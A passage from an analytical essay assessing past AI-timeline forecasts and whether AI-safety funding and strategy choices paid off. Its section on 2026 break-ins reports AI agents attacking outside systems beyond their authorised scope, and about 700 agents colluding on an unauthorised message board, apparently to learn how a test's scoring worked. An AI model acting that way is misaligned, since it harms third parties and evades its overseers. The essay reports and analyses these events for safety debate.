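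He also shared one of Cotra's errors, underestimating how quickly training methods would improve. He borrowed her projections, sped them up by about half, and wrote that better methods would cut the compute needed to train a giant model about tenfold between 2020 and 2025. Epoch estimates a threefold gain each year, which compounds to 243-fold (3^5) over five years.

This is still a remarkable record for an essay from 2021, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. People reread old predictions that came true and forget most of the others, and Kokotajlo admitted to some luck with the exact years. He later wrote that his median had been about 2029, and that AI took over in his unfinished chapter on 2027. It annoyed him that many readers who expected AGI in 20 years or more had found the published part plausible. He thought the abilities in his story were already close to those needed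 to automate AI research, and asked anyone who disagreed to name what was missing. Someone with a plausible answer could accept every correct prediction in the table and still expect AGI in 2045.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional leading company from 2025. In the scenario, AI automates all of the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group later added a note that 2027 was its most likely year and its median estimates were somewhat later, so events can lag behind the scenario without contradicting the group's forecasts.

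The AI Futures Project then graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), comparing how fast each measure had moved with its pace in the scenario. It estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the scenario had predicted a lead of three to nine months.

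The 65% figure depends on debatable choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged within categories first. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the group's forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published version, which contained an error. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives 80% in August 2025 for a model that the group scored at 74.5%, probably because it counts results from a setup that gave the model several attempts.

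The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take about 49 months (32 ÷ 0.65), until May 2029. The group expected compute to grow more slowly in later years, and estimated that the period from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reassessed the scenario and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as its working figure. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because the project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including those for coding, where scores had been disappointing. The project also acknowledged that the scenario was clearly wrong about China. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and nothing like that seems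 to have happened. The largest numerical error was in how many people would name AI as an important public issue.

By November the group thought that one measure, the speed-up from AI, had moved ahead of the scenario. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. In August it had been much further behind schedule than the other measures. Such a large change in three months suggests that nobody measures it well yet, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

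### Cotra's yearly predictions

Cotra now publishes predictions that can be checked each December. For 2025, she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue. She predicted that the main AI companies' annualised revenue would grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. She suspected that the starting figure was too low. If it was really $6.4 billion, revenue grew nearly fivefold, while she had predicted almost fourfold growth.

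Other respondents to the same survey also overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, expecting 88% when the result was 81%, and underestimated revenue by a factor of about two. Forecasters usually worry about the opposite error, that models will do well on tests but be less useful than their scores suggest.

Cotra raised her expectations for 2026, but her revenue forecast may still have been too low. Her median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion by December. Axios cited unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), and Reuters had already reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic. If both reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed her forecast for all three companies by the autumn. She also predicted a score of 169 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and GPT-6 Astra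 scored 167 in September.

Her third main prediction was that the longest tasks AI completes half the time would take a skilled person 24 hours. This may be impossible to score, because METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

She also gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than a quarter. In 2020 she had given transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. The two events differ, but the comparison shows that she had come to expect advanced AI much sooner.

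### Yudkowsky or Cotra?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter questioned whether Cotra's 2050 median had held up worse than Yudkowsky's own expectations. Yudkowsky rarely gives dates, so the commenter relied on two half-joking statements. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he remarked that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to start kindergarten, which would be in 2028. A generous reading of these statements puts his median for AI that could kill everyone between 2028 and 2030.

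Cotra had forecast a different event, so the commenter guessed at a comparable date for her. If transformative AI came in 2050, AI that could kill all humans and then run the economy without them might come around 2056. The commenter proposed counting Yudkowsky's prediction as the better one if such AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra's if it arrives later.

The proposed cut-off is earlier than the midpoint between 2029 and 2056, which is around 2042. But a forecaster who expects a wait of 10 years when the actual wait is 20 has arguably made as large an error as one who expects 40. Counted from 2020, the two forecasts imply waits of about 9 and 36 years. A wait of 18 years, twice the first and half the second, ends in 2038, so the proposed cut-off is reasonable. The commenter gave a 55% chance of arrival by 2037 and so considered Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

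Yudkowsky replied that he had never offered a date of his own. He had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if he had to say which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky had argued hard against 2050 and almost never against very short timelines, and that this implied he had a view on timelines.

Yudkowsky looks right so far that Cotra's forecast was too late, because she moved her median up to 2040 within two years. His own implied dates are at much greater risk of proving wrong. He wins his bet with Caplan only if humanity is extinct by 2030, which is a stronger claim than AGI by 2030. Otherwise, Caplan can collect in a little over three years.

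### Forecasts that were too early

Some influential people have instead predicted AGI too early. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected it by now. Anthropic has also officially predicted "powerful AI", which it compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%, using its own definition of powerful AI.

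"Situational Awareness", a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

Kokotajlo argued that people who predicted AGI too early are far outnumbered by those who dismissed it as science fiction. He pointed to DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who was already predicting in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. That is a fair reply to people who never took AGI seriously. But Legg is an example that looks good in hindsight, and in the same decade Yudkowsky made confident forecasts that turned out badly.

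The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. When "AI 2027" came out, Eli Lifland's median date for AI that could replace human programmers was 2030. By the end of 2025, his median was early 2032 for a slightly easier milestone called an automated coder, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In April 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland moved his median to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028.

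They changed their minds partly because the task lengths METR measured were doubling about every four months, faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to complete, 80% of the time, programming tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling every four months, going from one year to three takes a little over six months, so roughly a third of his shift came from his impression of one model.

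No large organisation seems to have returned to its earlier priorities when timelines lengthened. 80,000 Hours kept its strategy, and Coefficient Giving increased its spending on technical safety. This is partly defensible, because forecasts lengthened by only a couple of years and shortened again within months, before an organisation could have hired for a different plan. A later median may also do little to reduce the chance that advanced AI arrives early. But if an organisation cites earlier dates as a reason to change and ignores later ones, its forecasts influence its priorities less than it suggested.

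### Fast and slow at the end of 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a simple way to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. It assumes that the number of times faster AI makes programmers, minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was 2 times, that the doubling time was 5 months, and that an automated coder would require a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives roughly May 2028.

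The forecast depends heavily on the speed-up it starts from. An earlier METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were too low. Starting from 1.2 would make the forecast date about a year later. The forecasters also had two other methods, based on revenue and on task length, and were encouraged that all three gave similar dates. But they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

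METR's November estimate led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts earlier again, and all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown by companies or governments, so a later arrival after such a slowdown would not refute their forecasts.

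NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic has similarly changed his forecast. He now thinks that full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor, is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. One reason was that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat human experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost, in a test of research judgment on eight tasks from real AI development. The test covered designing experiments and reading results, but not choosing which problem to study.

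Of the people known for caution, Paul Christiano has changed his view the most. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people are only now reacting to evidence they should have accepted months ago.

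Other forecasters still differ from this group by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave median dates for AGI of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. In July, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
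|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Clark, October | AI that can build its own better successors | More likely 2027 than 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November | The same AI researcher as Lifland | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July | A general AI system that passes a set of tests | October 2032 |
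| Ord, March | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | AI better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from these definitions. AI could automate AI research and still fail the last test because of a single occupation it could not automate. The later surveys also predate METR's November estimate, which might have changed some answers. But the people with the shortest timelines do not expect other occupations to lag far behind. In April, the AI Futures Project answered "Yes" when a reader asked whether it saw even odds that AI would match expert mechanical engineers by July 2029, including by designing and programming a robot that could win a university competition.

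## Did acting on those forecasts pay off?

To judge the field's choices, we have to ask separately whether the forecast was right, whether the decision was sensible given the evidence at the time, and whether the result was good, because the answers can differ. MIRI's engineering programme failed, but the forecast behind it has not been proved wrong, and nobody can yet say whether the programme was a sensible risk.

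### A sound choice can look foolish

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. A ten-year training programme is worth 1 if advanced AI arrives early, because few of the trainees are ready, and 10 if it arrives late. A short research project is worth 4 either way. If p is the chance of early arrival, the training programme is worth on average

1 × p + 10 × (1 − p) = 10 − 9p.

The programme's expected value falls to 4 when p is two-thirds, so the programme is the better choice unless early arrival is more than two-thirds likely. A funder who puts the chance at 20% expects 8.2 from the programme and should choose it. If AI then arrives early, the funder gets 1 instead of 4, and critics will say the funder ignored the danger. The choice was still right when the funder made it, because the 20% forecast already allowed for early arrival one time in five.

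The funder's forecast could also have been badly wrong without changing the decision. If the chance of early AI is 60%, the programme is still worth 4.6 and remains the better choice, so a funder who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at 60% should do the same thing. Splitting the money evenly would give 2.5 if AI comes early and 7 if it comes late. At a 20% chance of early AI, that averages 6.1, which is worse than funding the programme alone, but it avoids the worst result. Coefficient Giving's policy of spreading its bets across different futures has the same effect.

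A real training programme may do better than 1 if AI comes early. A summer programme for software engineers, for example, produces researchers much sooner than a doctorate does. Anyone who reviewed MATS after its tiny first cohort would have found little to praise, but Coefficient Giving now credits it with supplying a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes.

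The evidence for this success comes from interested parties. MATS reports its own employment figures, and Berger disclosed that his wife works there. MATS also admits only 4–7% of applicants, so many of the people it admits might have entered the field anyway. Berger cites MATS as an example of how early grants compound over five or ten years, though he wonders how far this will hold as AI progress speeds up.

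Outcome bias is the habit of judging decisions by their results. People who expect to be judged this way may also decide badly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025, Ajeya Cotra discussed a plan for Open Philanthropy to hold billions of dollars until AI starts to automate its own development, then spend the money quickly on AI systems that do safety research. Her interviewer, Wiblin, could imagine the funder dithering for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra agreed, and added that some grants needed three or four layers of approval.

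This plan complicates the usual advice that a funder who expects AI soon should spend soon. When Cotra spoke, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money was paying for salaries. If AI systems will soon do research better than most of the people a funder now supports, a dollar held back for a few years may buy much more research. Training researchers may also turn out to be worth less than it seems today, and the most valuable early work may be whatever necessarily takes years, such as stockpiling protective equipment or getting governments used to the idea of a treaty.

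OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do a growing part of their safety work. Cotra thought the most likely reason for these plans to fail was that the companies would not move enough AI labour from building stronger systems to making them safe. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent AI researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety. Experts outside the companies would then be just as necessary as before.

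### Spotting problems early

Cotra's 2020 forecast put transformative AI too late, but she was much better at predicting the problems developers would meet on the way. Wiblin began the interview by listing points she had made on his podcast two and a half years earlier that had since become more prominent. She had talked about testing whether models can carry out long tasks on their own, reading the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer, and using probes, which are simple detectors that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. By 2025, Wiblin said, using probes to stop dangerous conversations was fairly standard, and reading models' reasoning was probably still the dominant way to monitor them. She had also warned that a model trained not to misbehave may only learn to hide its misbehaviour better, and later research supported her.

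Hosts tend to mention their guests' successes, and Wiblin noted that his guest had not come up with all these ideas herself. The list still suggests that knowing which dangerous abilities to look for was more useful than knowing when they would appear, as long as somebody built the tests in time.

Timelines did affect when Open Philanthropy started paying for such tests. In late 2023 Cotra asked researchers to propose difficult, realistic tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking a flight or getting software to work. Few people worked on agents then, and she wanted early notice if they became effective. Open Philanthropy spent $25 million on these tests, part of which paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability that many standard evaluations now include.

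She also asked for other kinds of evidence, such as surveys and controlled trials, but got far fewer proposals and funded only $2–3 million of work. Some of that money went to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median date for AGI, 2050, is among the latest in the field, even though the funder was preparing for AI to come early.

Cotra was fairly happy with the results, but conceded that she could have funded twice as much work across ten areas with less effort. The tests also stop being useful once models reach the top scores, so researchers have to keep writing harder ones. She thought benchmark scores alone would not persuade anyone to raise the alarm, because tests are tidier than real work and consistently make AI look more useful than it is. She wanted companies to report how much AI was speeding up their own research, though they have commercial reasons to keep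 that quiet.

Open Philanthropy's earlier technical grants are harder to judge. Cotra said that most decisions between 2015 and 2022 depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. The funder had never fully worked out how a line of research would produce a useful technique, or how that technique would help prevent an AI takeover. There was a reasonable case for this, since working it out would have taken months, delayed the money and probably led the funder to support a range of research anyway. But the funder also made few predictions that could be checked, so people can now argue about whether the research succeeded without agreeing on what would have counted as success.

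Research that has clearly progressed might have done so without the safety field. Commenters on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. One thought it hard to deny that the work was progressing by its own standards. Another doubted that the safety community had made it start earlier or grow faster, since companies have commercial reasons to understand their own models. This doubt applies less to Cotra's agent tests, which she funded when hardly anyone else was working on them.

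Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI work until 2023 and now works at Anthropic, thinks people can now do much more useful work on AI safety. Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with him, recalled that AI safety used to mean theorising or trying to persuade other people to care, with little feedback. Karnofsky listed 39 concrete projects he wanted to see happen. This change, like the earlier turn to experiments, came mostly from better models, but early funding helped ensure that trained people were available to take up the projects.

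### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

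Researchers had expected this kind of behaviour for at least ten years, but that did not prevent it. In 2016 Amodei and his co-authors warned of reward hacking, using the example of a robot that switched off its own vision. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If OpenAI was monitoring the agents' written reasoning at the time, that monitoring did not catch the attack before Hugging Face did.

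Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

These attacks are awkward for people who campaigned for dangerous-ability tests, because the tests gave the agents a target and the opportunity to attack it. The best answer is that a model able to do this in a test could also do it while working for a customer, and the company should find that out before releasing it. But this argument holds only if the company keeps the test sealed off from the internet, and two of the most safety-conscious developers did not do this.

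Earlier preparation was more useful after the attacks. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research had both published reports on it. Redwood is best known for its work on AI control, which means safely getting useful work from a model that may be untrustworthy. Neither group could have done this if it had needed to recruit staff and learn how agents behave first. When Amodei and Sam Altman then promised to let outside evaluators into their companies, suitable groups already existed.

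Internal tests also led OpenAI to shelve the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to keep reliably within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The record for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, is less encouraging. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model attacked out-of-bounds targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, according to the Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The public learned this more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling the model out.

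In her interview, Cotra asked companies to publish their most worrying safety incidents and expected them to find this embarrassing. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed some serious incidents, which is a real change in practice, though Hugging Face had already made public the attack it suffered.

### Did the warnings bring the danger closer?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor judged the whole field much more harshly. He is an analyst who has been around the rationalist community, the readers and researchers who gathered around Yudkowsky's essays. He argued that the field inspired the companies it now fears by telling people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful.

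A good deal of history supports his view. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn was another important early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. From 2015, effective altruist leaders invited AI laboratories to speak and recruit at their conferences, and leading figures in the field did not begin to criticise the laboratories publicly until 2022.

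Landau-Taylor also argued that the field could have foreseen this. In 2013 he asked two prominent rationalists, including MIRI's leader at the time, whether raising awareness might inspire people to build the technology faster. He recalled that both thought this was plausible and that neither tried to show that the benefits outweighed the risk. If he remembers correctly, the decision can be faulted on what people knew at the time, as well as for its result. But he published his account more than eleven years after the conversations, and the other two people's versions are missing.

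The field's defenders can reply that without public warnings there would have been fewer safety researchers, fewer funders and no policy groups for politicians to consult after ChatGPT. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* had chosen to talk to people only in private, and thought this might not have accomplished much but at least had not helped bring about OpenAI. Neither side can show how much later DeepMind or OpenAI would have appeared without the warnings. The criticism is also more about publicity than timelines, since a warning about 2060 could have inspired Musk too.

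Landau-Taylor predicted that the turn to policy would backfire in the same way. He expected the American government, once persuaded that AI was all-important, to develop it for military purposes. Nearly two years later, the government still relies mostly on voluntary commitments, which is neither the military programme he predicted nor the slowdown campaigners wanted. One commenter said the field had mostly avoided governments until two or three years earlier because it feared military AI. Another wished the field had not thought this way ten years ago, because it might then have tried something that worked better.

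A different reply was that governments could speed up safety research more easily than AI development. The commenter estimated that $0.1 billion a year was spent on safety and $200 billion on capabilities, so an extra billion for each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by half a percent. The safety figure is a little low, since Coefficient Giving alone spent more than that on technical safety work in 2025, but the gap is still very large. It is less clear whether safety researchers could use the money, since funders have long struggled to find enough people and projects.

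Several readers also said the essay misdescribed the policy groups, most of which want transparency or more safety research rather than a pause. Cotra's account supports them. She described two recent laws, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, as mostly about transparency, with protections for whistleblowers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this kind of work inside government with tangible results, but cites a Social Change Lab report that found most advocacy slow and cut off from public feeling.

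### Is extra time worth having?

Landau-Taylor doubted that slowing AI down would help, even if it could be done. He argued that American institutions had been getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years would probably leave a less competent government in charge when AGI arrived. He recommended improving universities, companies and the civil service instead, which would be worthwhile even if AGI never came.

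The most common reply was that people want extra time for technical research, which accumulates even while institutions decline. How much extra time helps depends on the research. One commenter reviewed about ten years of work on agent foundations and did not think it was clearly a tenth of what was needed. Taken literally, that means the work would take more than a century in total at the same pace, though the commenter was unsure that progress adds up so evenly. Another commenter, who was more hopeful, thought the field looked on track to finish in a hundred years. Even then, five more years would cover only about a twentieth of the work.

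Extra time is easier to justify for experiments and for responding to accidents. In a discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader expected dangerous AI to cause damage short of extinction first, and thought slower development would give people time to fix their mistakes. The events of 2026 partly support this view. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slower pace, though it is unclear whether they will have time to act on it.

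Landau-Taylor's claim that there is no good argument for when AGI will arrive drew the most criticism. Readers pointed out that people build defences against asteroids without knowing when one will hit. But one commenter conceded that many people in the field hold short timelines only because others do, and cannot discuss the reasons in any depth. This commenter wanted more research on raising human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on alignment, and recalled discussing it with more than five funders, all of whom said it didn't matter because timelines were short.

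The reply is incomplete. A funder can reasonably reject intelligence research, but needs an estimate of its benefit as well as a date for AI. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the research is worth nothing if AI comes early, and that the alternative is a short project worth 4 whenever AI comes. At a 20% chance of early arrival, the research is the better choice if it is worth more than 5 when AI comes late. At 60% it has to be worth more than 10, and at 90% more than 40. Landau-Taylor thought that even 25 years would be astonishingly fast for developing the technology, and the first people to benefit would then need another 25 to grow up and start work. If he is right, few plausible AI timelines are long enough for the research to help, though other commenters expected the technology much sooner.

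### What became of the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the best single test of these disagreements, because the funder explained its reasons at the time. It was right on one point, as OpenAI became as important as it expected.

Discussing the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*), Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad in itself, but did not think this was the only consideration. In his view, OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help govern the company at an early and crucial stage.

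That influence did not last. According to Landau-Taylor, Karnofsky left the board because of his connection to Anthropic, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, took the seat. In 2023 she took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who defended slower development blamed safety leaders for carrying out the attempt terribly. The failure is weak evidence about whether the grant was sensible in 2017, since nobody could have predicted those events. But a funder paying for influence has to consider how long it will last, and a single board seat gave little lasting influence over a company that would soon need billions of dollars from others.

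### The episodes compared

In the table below, confidence refers to how well the evidence supports the verdict.

| Belief | Action | Verdict | Who gives it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2035 had become more likely | MIRI's engineering programme, from 2017 | Failed, for reasons still unclear | Soares, who led it | High |
| New theory might hasten AGI | MIRI's secrecy, from 2018 | Helped researchers think freely, but hid the causes of failure | Soares for the benefit, outside critics for the cost | Low |
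| AGI might come from existing methods | Experiments on current models, including RLHF | Useful, but also helped to sell AI | Christiano, with critics who think the harm was larger | Medium |
| More compute would keep improving models | The founding of Anthropic | A commercial success with a disputed effect on the race | Amodei in favour, Landau-Taylor against | Low on the race |
| At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Open Philanthropy's grants for training and new research centres | Paid off, though slowly | Berger, for the funder | Medium |
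| The same belief | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | Right about OpenAI's importance, but the influence was lost | Karnofsky in favour, Landau-Taylor against | Medium |
| Transformative AI around 2050 | Probably few grants | The date was too late | Cotra, who moved it earlier | High on the date |
| AI agents might soon become effective | Grants for agent tests, from 2023 | Developers now use them, but they do not prevent accidents | Cotra on their use | High |
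| Research would not finish in time | The turn to policy, after 2022 | Won an audience, but few binding rules | Transformer on the gains, MIRI's dissenting colleague on the limits | Medium |
| AGI by 2030 was plausible | 80,000 Hours' focus on AGI, from 2025 | Too early to judge | Its staff report that it has gone well internally | Low |

Most of the favourable verdicts come from the people who made the decisions, and the harshest often come from people who already disagreed with the strategy. Admissions of failure are better evidence because they go against the speaker's interest. Soares judged his own programme a failure, and Berger said that his organisation had spent too slowly. Some outsiders are harsher than either. One critic who follows Open Philanthropy closely thinks its overall effect on the world has been bad, but is much less confident of this after allowing for the limits its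 main donor imposed.
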